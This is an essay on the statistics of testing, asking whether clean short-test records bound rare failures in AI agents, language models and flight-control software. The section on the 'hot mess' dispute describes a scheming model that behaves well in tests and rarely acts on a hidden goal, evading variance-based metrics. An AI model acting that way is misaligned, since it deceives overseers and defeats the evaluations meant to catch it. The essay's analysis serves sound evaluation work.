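# Do steady results in short tests predict rare failures in long deployment?

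## What a short run of steady results can show

People rarely put a system to serious use without testing it first, but the tests are nearly always few and short compared with the deployment that follows. Engineers feed simulated emergencies to reactor shutdown software, banks check a risk model against past trading days, and AI developers send a few thousand prompts to a new language model before they release it. A model that handled 2,000 test prompts may go on to answer hundreds of millions of questions, and a controller that ran for an hour at a time in the laboratory may later run for months without a restart.

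Steady results in a short test may reveal little about rare, serious failures later on, because a small sample usually contains nothing from the *tail* of the distribution, the part that holds its rare, extreme values. The failures that people fear most are in the tail. A *run* is one attempt at a task, or one session of operation, from start to finish. Results have *low variance* when they differ little from one run to the next in the sample observed. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per run, or per query, hour or mile, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. *Exposure* is the total amount of operation, whether already observed in tests or planned for deployment.

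### When a run can only pass or fail

Score a failed run as 1 and a passed run as 0, and write p for the failure rate per run. The average score is then p. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared score is p as well, which gives:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

So for pass/fail results the variance is not a separate fact about the system. Anyone who knows p can compute it. The same goes for a sample: with k failures in n runs, the variance of the scores is (k/n)(1 − k/n), which is zero when k is zero. A tester who reports "no failures in 1,000 runs, and zero variance too" has reported one fact twice. (A system that failed all 1,000 runs would also show zero variance.)

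Steady results can produce misleading error bars, because the usual formula uses the sample variance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that when a language model gets every question right, the standard error is zero and the error bar vanishes, "which is clearly not right". The problem also affects imperfect scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, error bars with a nominal 95% confidence contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the problem is worst with small samples and high pass rates, which are what a short test of a promising system produces.

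### The zero-failure bound

A better method starts from the probability of the clean record itself. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a record becomes. One can therefore ask for the highest p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

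Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues introduced it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated the highest rate of such injuries consistent with each series. These limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. The approximation is close even for small series. For 20 patients it gives a limit of 15%, compared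 with an exact 14%.

If a system has completed 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3% per run. At that rate, a planned deployment of a million runs would produce about 3,000 failures, even though no one has yet seen the system fail. To lower the bound to one failure per million runs, testers would need about three million clean runs, three times the planned deployment.

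The 3,000 is an upper bound rather than a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, stress that 3/n is a worst case compatible with the record, and that a decision-maker often wants a sense of the likely rate too. They propose 2/(5n) as a central estimate, which for 1,000 clean runs gives 0.04%, or 400 failures in a million. They also warn that combining several such worst cases compounds the pessimism. Their estimate is suitable for comparing two procedures, but a promise that the rate stays below some limit should rest on the bound. "95% confidence" means that a system with a rate at or above the bound would produce so clean a record at most one time in twenty, not that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying under the bound. Getting a probability for the rate itself requires Bayesian methods, which combine the record with a prior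 belief about p.

The same formula also gives the probability that a system with a known failure rate will complete a test without failing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) tabulates this probability for red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Two of the table's columns match the sizes of existing public test sets, 520 and 2,100 prompts.

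| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these numbers partly to defend short tests, and the defence seems right for higher failure rates. If a system fails on 1 prompt in 100, about 300 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For deciding whether the rate is 1% or half that, 520 prompts without a failure provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would. Short tests are much less informative about the rates at the bottom of the table. For deciding whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that, one observed failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as 520 prompts without one, because systems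 with either rate would nearly always get through 520 prompts without failing.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, but test runs often come in clusters. If 1,000 runs are really 40 tasks with 25 attempts each, and attempts at the same task tend to go the same way, they provide less information than 1,000 independent runs would. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 294 independent ones and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur calls substituting this smaller number for n a first-order heuristic and recommends modelling the dependence directly. The effect can be larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models reason in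 games, found that intervals became a median of 4.1 times wider when the calculation accounted for trials that share a prompt and a game.

Clustering also makes it easy to mistake the unit of a failure rate. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published about Claude 2, one of its early language models. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of them. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Users receive individual responses, and the failure rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic reported.

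### When outcomes have a size

Many tests measure an amount, such as money lost or metres off target. In these tests, low variance adds information beyond the average, since two systems with the same average can scatter very differently around it. But the *sample variance* comes only from the runs that the testers saw. The *true variance* covers every outcome the system could produce, weighted by its probability, including outcomes that no tester has seen.

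A short test can easily miss a kind of disaster that is almost certain to happen in long deployment. Suppose the losses from a system's ordinary runs have a variance of 1, and each run also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units. The probability that 1,000 test runs contain no disaster is 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%. A million deployed runs would contain about ten disasters on average, and the chance that they contain none is around 1 in 22,000.

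The disaster has probability p = 0.00001 and causes a fixed loss of 1,000, so it adds p(1 − p) × 1,000², or about 10, to the true variance, bringing it to about 11. In 99 batches out of 100, however, the testers will compute a sample variance of about 1.

*Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) states the standard theorem that the sample variance is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches equals the true variance. The example is consistent with this theorem. In the one batch out of 100 that catches a disaster, a single loss of 1,000 units among 1,000 runs adds about 1,000 to the sample variance. The other 99 batches add nothing, so the average addition is about 10, as the theorem requires. But no individual batch has a sample variance near the true value of 11, so the theorem is little help to a tester who has only one batch.

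Making the ordinary runs steadier does not help either. If the engineers cut the ordinary variance from 1 to 0.01, the variance in a sample without disasters will fall about a hundredfold, but the true variance will fall only from 11 to 10.01, and disasters will be as frequent as before. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 runs without a disaster still allow a disaster rate of 0.3%. If each disaster causes a loss of 1,000 units, that rate would mean a true variance of about 3,000.

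### Chebyshev's inequality

It may still seem that a small variance must limit the tail somehow, and there is a famous result to that effect. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Write σ for the standard deviation, the square root of the true variance. The probability that an outcome lies at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k²:

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

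The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves in a few lines that at most 1/k² of outcomes can lie kσ or more from the mean μ. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from μ. Every outcome at least kσ away has a squared distance of at least k²σ². If such outcomes made up more than 1/k² of the total, they alone would push the average above σ², which is impossible.

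When the true variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a close bound in the disaster example. A loss of 1,000 units is 1,000/√11 standard deviations from the mean, so its probability is at most 11/1,000,000, or 1.1 in 100,000. The actual probability is 1 in 100,000. The bound is usually much looser. For a bell curve, the bound on outcomes beyond three standard deviations is 11%, while the actual figure is about 0.3%. The bound is tight when a variable is almost always zero and very rarely huge, and *Topics in Ramsey Theory* (2014) gives an example of this shape where the bound equals the true probability.

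The testers have only the sample variance, which is 1. Using it in the formula gives a "bound" of 1 in 1,000,000, a tenth of the true rate. If the ordinary runs had been perfectly steady, the bound would have been zero. The answer is wrong even though the inequality is sound, because σ² in the formula is the true variance. The argument is circular, since knowing the true variance requires already knowing about the disasters.

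Chebyshev's inequality has a version for people who have only a sample. In *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) warn that using estimates in place of the true mean and variance can give unreliable results, and they build on a 1984 formula by Saw and colleagues. That formula uses the sample mean and variance to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run lands far from the sample average. It requires only that the runs be independent draws from the same distribution. The limit never drops below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of runs observed, no matter how many sample standard deviations count as "far". This is because if one of N + 1 runs is extreme, it is as likely to be the last as any other. After 1,000 runs, the limit is at best 1 in 1,001, which allows about 1,000 extreme runs in a million however steady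 the sample was.

Getting below that requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. A bell curve is the most common choice, but a terrible one for disasters of this kind. Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values observed, is a more careful choice.

### Exposure, conditions and time

A short record of good results can be misleading if there was too little testing for rare failures to appear, if test conditions differed from those in deployment, or if the failure rate changed over time.

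The problem in all the arithmetic so far is too little exposure. More testing of the same kind fixes this, but the amount needed depends on the failure, and a test programme that is ample for common faults can be far too small for rare ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers a measure they can track. It sorts the failures found in a collection of AI agents' working sessions into 538 categories and puts an upper limit on the probability of meeting a category not yet seen. The limit stays valid however long testing continues, so testers can check it as they go.

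A difference between test and deployment conditions, which statisticians call *distribution shift*, is a worse problem because more runs of the same test do nothing to fix it. Kaur describes a system that fails only in situations that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of deployment. Such a system can pass any number of tests and still fail nearly every time in use. A clean test record therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two sets of situations. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts might well resemble real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large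 public collection of such requests that would settle the question.

The third problem is that probabilities can change over time. A process is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same, and every formula above assumes this by using a single p for all runs, past and future. Sometimes the surroundings change while the system does not. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports 118 failures of AI coding agents, nearly all of them logged within six weeks. The largest class, 48 of the 118, came from documentation whose instructions had once been correct but no longer were. These failures kept recurring after new checks were added. This is one person's log of one set-up, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

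The risk of failure can also change within a single run. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, 1,000 separate one-hour tests are as good as one 1,000-hour run, but if it rises during the run, the short tests miss the later hours, when the risk is higher. For example, suppose a system's hazard rate starts at zero after each restart and grows in proportion to the time since then, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure within the first hour. The probability that a thousand one-hour tests, each begun with a restart, will all pass is 99.9%. A single 1,000-hour run has the same total exposure, but the chance of failure within t hours grows roughly as t² at first and reaches 63% by the end of the run.

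What a system carries over from one attempt to the next can matter just as much. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that might complete a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent at each stage ten times, and it never passes. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task during deployment. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty results support that claim for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for 10. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a stage is never higher in deployment than it was when the testers set that stage up for it. The paper states this assumption, but the test does not check it.

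## AI agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. It may complete a task on one run and fail on the next, even with the same instructions and starting conditions. Developers have usually tested an agent once on each task and reported the share it completes. Some researchers now repeat each task several times and measure how consistent the results are. Consistency is valuable in work such as processing airline refunds, but it is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

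### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm that does.

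The Princeton team measured these with twelve metrics on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, to minimize randomness in how the model picks words. The results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the server.

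Across two years of new models, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Every model scored low on outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all pass or all fail. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. Recent models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules than older ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when a request was reworded.

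The team used only two benchmarks and built one kind of agent for each, which is a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

### Full marks for always failing

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of pass/fail results. If an agent fails a share p of its runs on a task, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

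1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that pass. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five passes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two.

An agent that fails every time gets full marks because the team wanted a metric that does not depend on accuracy. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and always fails on the other 40%, its owner can find the bad tasks and keep the agent away from them. If it has a 40% chance of failing on every task, the owner cannot avoid the failures by withholding particular tasks. The formula would be useless as a measure of safety, because an agent that made the same forbidden change to a customer's booking on every run would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing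 goals its user does not share.

Five runs also make agents look steadier than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run has a true score of zero, but five runs can't split evenly between passes and failures, and its measured score averages 0.2. An agent that fails 10% of runs has a true score of 0.64 and an average measured score of 0.71.

The team averages consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score and leaves safety out. They argue that violations are a tail phenomenon, and that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration as breaking a hard constraint. This seems right, but the safety score is still an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the mean severity of violations, with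 minor violations counting 0.25 and severe ones 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one on 4%.

A small benchmark will also miss most rare violations. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe violation on each run would complete all 130 τ-bench runs without a severe violation about 88% of the time.

### Passing every time

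*τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark, proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. This is stricter than the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit airline refunds, because a wrong refund takes effect when the agent issues it.

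To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it n times, count the c passes, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes. With four passes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs are all passes, so the estimate is 0.6. A task the agent always fails contributes zero, even though its results are steady.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that for a single task with failure rate p, pass^k equals (1 − p)^k if the runs are independent. This formula doesn't hold for an average over tasks with different failure rates. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and on all eight attempts at 25% of the tasks. If every task had the same 39% failure rate, GPT-4o would have succeeded on all eight attempts at only 0.61^8, or about 2%, of them. The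 actual figure was far higher because the tasks differed, and GPT-4o passed some of them nearly every time.

The same pattern is more extreme in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 tasks in business software, each run 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts and passed 46.89% of the tasks on all 20 runs (its pass^20). If every task had been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so Astra must pass roughly half the tasks nearly every time and fail most of its attempts at the rest. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 was much more erratic, succeeding at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but with a pass^20 of only 17.60%. Among coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to succeed instead of just one.

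Other agents fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best scored 0.111. The failures recurred when the agents repeated the same tasks.

A perfect score on a task can be weak evidence of reliability after only a few runs. By the zero-failure bound, five passes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate p as high as 45%, the value at which (1 − p)^5 equals 0.05. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60%, but it is too rough for so few runs.) Among many tasks, some perfect records will be luck. An agent with a 20% chance of failing each run of each of GAIA's 165 tasks would still pass all five runs on about 54 of them.

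### A hundred samples per prompt

More repeats give a better estimate for each task. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used this approach, called APST, to test single responses from four language models. The 90 prompts covered 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and weapons. A shallow test collected three responses to each prompt, and a deep test collected 100, both at temperature zero. Another language model judged the responses.

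On the shallow test, two small models looked almost equally safe. Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. On the deep test, 19.5% of Gemma's responses failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's.

The shallow and deep scores aren't directly comparable, because the shallow test gave half marks to responses that neither refused a harmful request nor clearly helped with it, while the deep test counted them as failures. These responses made up most of Gemma's failures in the deep test. Applying the shallow scoring to the deep results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, still well below the shallow scores. The extra samples don't explain the remaining gap, since three responses per prompt should give the same average as a hundred, apart from chance. The gap is too large to be likely by chance, so the two tests probably differed in some other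 way as well.

Testing each prompt more times helps show which prompts are unreliable. A prompt with a 5% failure rate per response has an 86% chance of passing three trials out of three, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 out of 100. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the test with more trials per prompt.

Broadwater also varied the temperature. Three of the models failed about equally often at every setting, but GPT-OSS failed most often at temperature zero, which people choose to make outputs more repeatable. It failed on about 8% of responses at zero and about 3% at 0.8.

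### Why repeats are not new tasks

Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial and concedes that correlation between responses would make his error estimates too optimistic. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know, because a hundred responses to one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but much weaker evidence about the prompts users will send.

The correction for clustered runs follows from the variance of an average. If a single result has variance v and any two results on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the average of m runs on that prompt has variance v[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. The average of n independent runs has variance v/n. These variances are equal when n = m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is the *effective sample size* for that prompt.

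Running 100 prompts 100 times each produces 10,000 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 198 independent runs (10,000 divided by 50.5).

| Runs per prompt (100 prompts, ρ = 0.5) | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 198 |

The last 9,000 runs add the equivalent of only 16 independent runs. More repeats could never raise the total above 200, whereas 10,000 different prompts, run once each, would count as 10,000. If all 10,000 repeated runs passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 1.5%, compared with 0.03% if the prompts were all different. The tester would also have to assume a value for ρ, because it can't be estimated when every run passes.

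A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The figures for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check. For pass/fail results, ρ is the variance of the pass rates across tasks divided by the total variance. A pass rate raised to the 20th power can't exceed its square, so the average squared pass rate must be at least 0.469. Subtracting the square of the average pass rate, 0.340, leaves a variance across tasks of at least 0.129. The total variance is 0.583 × 0.417, or 0.243, so ρ is at least 0.53, or about 0.5 after allowing for the noise in 20 runs. Astra's 10,140 runs therefore carry less information than a thousand independent ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* sensibly accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 results, to calculate confidence intervals.

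The more consistent an agent is on each task, the less we learn about other tasks by repeating the same ones. If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, ρ is 1, and the 10,000 runs provide only as much information as 100 independent runs. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 99% of the tasks it will meet in deployment and always fails on the other 1%. A random test of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including none that it fails, and repeating the same tasks doesn't change that chance.

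### The "hot mess" dispute

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model that goes wrong tends to go wrong in the same way each time. They split error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual results around that average:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Their coding experiments applied the squared-error version of this formula to software tests. If the model's code fails a test with probability p, the bias is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p² + p(1 − p) = p, so the variance share is 1 − p. A model that fails 90% of the time and one that fails 10% of the time have the same variance, 0.09, and the same outcome consistency, 0.64, but variance makes up 10% of the first model's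 error and 90% of the second's.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question. In larger models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

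Critics objected to this prediction more than to the measurements. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with tiny errors can score very high on it and still be dangerous. He also argues that the evidence on model size is mixed at best. In the discussion that followed, one of the Hot Mess paper's authors conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the results on reasoning length, which is that on many questions a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning.

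Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for the sloppy blog post that accompanied it but defended the paper. He says incoherence rises robustly in two of its three comparisons by scale or intelligence. But one of those is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations, and the other uses small models trained on a toy problem. The evidence on task length is stronger, and RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported it.

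They also disagree about scheming, in which a model behaves well while hiding a goal of its own. RobertM says the paper basically assumes this away. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true if the tests triggered the behaviour. But a schemer that behaved well throughout testing would produce no error from its hidden goal to split into bias and variance. If it instead acted on the goal in one run out of a thousand on a given task, the pass/fail arithmetic above would count 99.9% of the error as variance, even though a stable goal caused it.

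Hägele and colleagues accept that some models may be consistently wrong. Their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what they trained for. Where one exists, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model pursues the flawed objective more accurately. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about a related case, in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass validation but gradually diverge from the facts. She has a commercial interest because she founded a company that sells a way to detect this, but a validation test that checks only whether outputs agree would miss it.

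### Mixed records and steady ones

Mixed results are stronger evidence about an agent's reliability than steady ones. If an agent fails two runs out of five on a task, its failure rate on that task is at least 7.6% at 95% confidence, whereas five passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. High variance is therefore a warning that an agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Averaging helps much less when an agent takes actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

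Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they use an agent outside a trial. A consistency threshold would keep out erratic agents, and makes most sense where no person reviews the agent's work. But an agent that meets it may still make the same mistake every time, which only a comparison with the right answer will reveal. It may also fail on kinds of task that the testers never tried, or fail too rarely for five runs to show.

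## Flight-control and reactor-protection software

On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's controls and move the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a nuclear power station, a protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. Both kinds of software do a fixed job in surroundings that engineers understand well, so distribution shift should be less of a worry than for a chatbot. Even so, two papers from 1993 argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that software is as reliable as aviation requires.

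It may seem odd to give software a failure rate at all. A program doesn't wear out or corrode. Its faults are design mistakes that were there from the first day, and if it fails in certain circumstances, it will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, place the randomness in the inputs, since nobody knows when the outside world will next supply one that triggers a fault. If each input has a probability p of doing so and the system receives K inputs an hour, then:

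probability of failure within t hours = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

This is a constant hazard rate of pK per hour. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, chose it as the easy case. If p changed during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even more testing.

### A billion hours

The usual target for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this number is not unreasonable. A system that just meets the target would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Officially the target excludes software faults, because the industry's guidelines accepted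 that no available method could verify so low a rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the target comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover software too.

By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the software. The fleet in the example would fly only about 100 million hours in its 30 years, so the test would need about 30 times as many hours as the whole fleet would ever fly.

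Butler and Finelli set a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and considered tests that run until something fails. One copy of software that just met this target would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take 114 years to produce the first failure. A single failure is also poor evidence of the failure rate. To distinguish a system that meets the target from one ten times worse with reasonable confidence, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 10,000 copies about 342 years.

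A faster computer can help, but how much depends on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for the same target, assuming the test rig processes ten inputs a second.

| Inputs received in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
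| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A flight-control system receives about ten or more inputs a second, so it belongs in the top row. Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work per input and each answer must also be checked. Still, from the table, software that rarely has to act appears far easier to test than software that acts constantly.

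Developers normally repair the faults that testing reveals, and *reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program has become. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about another 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining faults cause failures less often and are harder to find. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without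 failures.

### Three programs and a vote

Engineers protect against hardware breakdowns by installing several copies of a component. Copies of a program share the same faults, so for software they have separate teams write different programs to one specification, and the system uses the majority output. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input.

If each of three versions fails independently on one execution in a million, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3 in a trillion (3p², where p is one in a million). For a program that runs once a second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Testers could measure each version's failure rate and calculate the rate of joint failure from it. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the same measurements are compatible with any joint failure rate from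 zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

They also show that a long test could easily mislead testers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

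In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which applies even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

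Hatton later analyzed Knight and Leveson's data and found that three versions with a vote were on average 5 to 9 times more reliable than one. This gain is useful but tiny compared with what we would get by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Experiments like this can refute independence but can't confirm it. To observe joint failures, researchers have to use programs that fail fairly often, so the results provide little evidence about programs that fail once in a billion hours.

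### What a clean record does to belief

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a system will survive its next flight, or its next thirty years, which the zero-failure bound doesn't give. In their calculation, λ is the unknown failure rate per hour, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing.

For a known λ, the probability of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge by giving every value of λ the same weight. The clean record then makes high values less credible, because a system with rate λ had only a probability of e^(−λt₀) of producing it. Rescaled so that the total is 1, the observer's belief about λ is now t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability over that belief gives:

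∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of survival is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should expect the system to have a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. To be 90% sure that the fleet will complete its 100 million hours without failure, the observer would need 900 million failure-free hours, or about 100,000 years. The earlier method, which is quite different, gave a figure of the same impractical order of magnitude.

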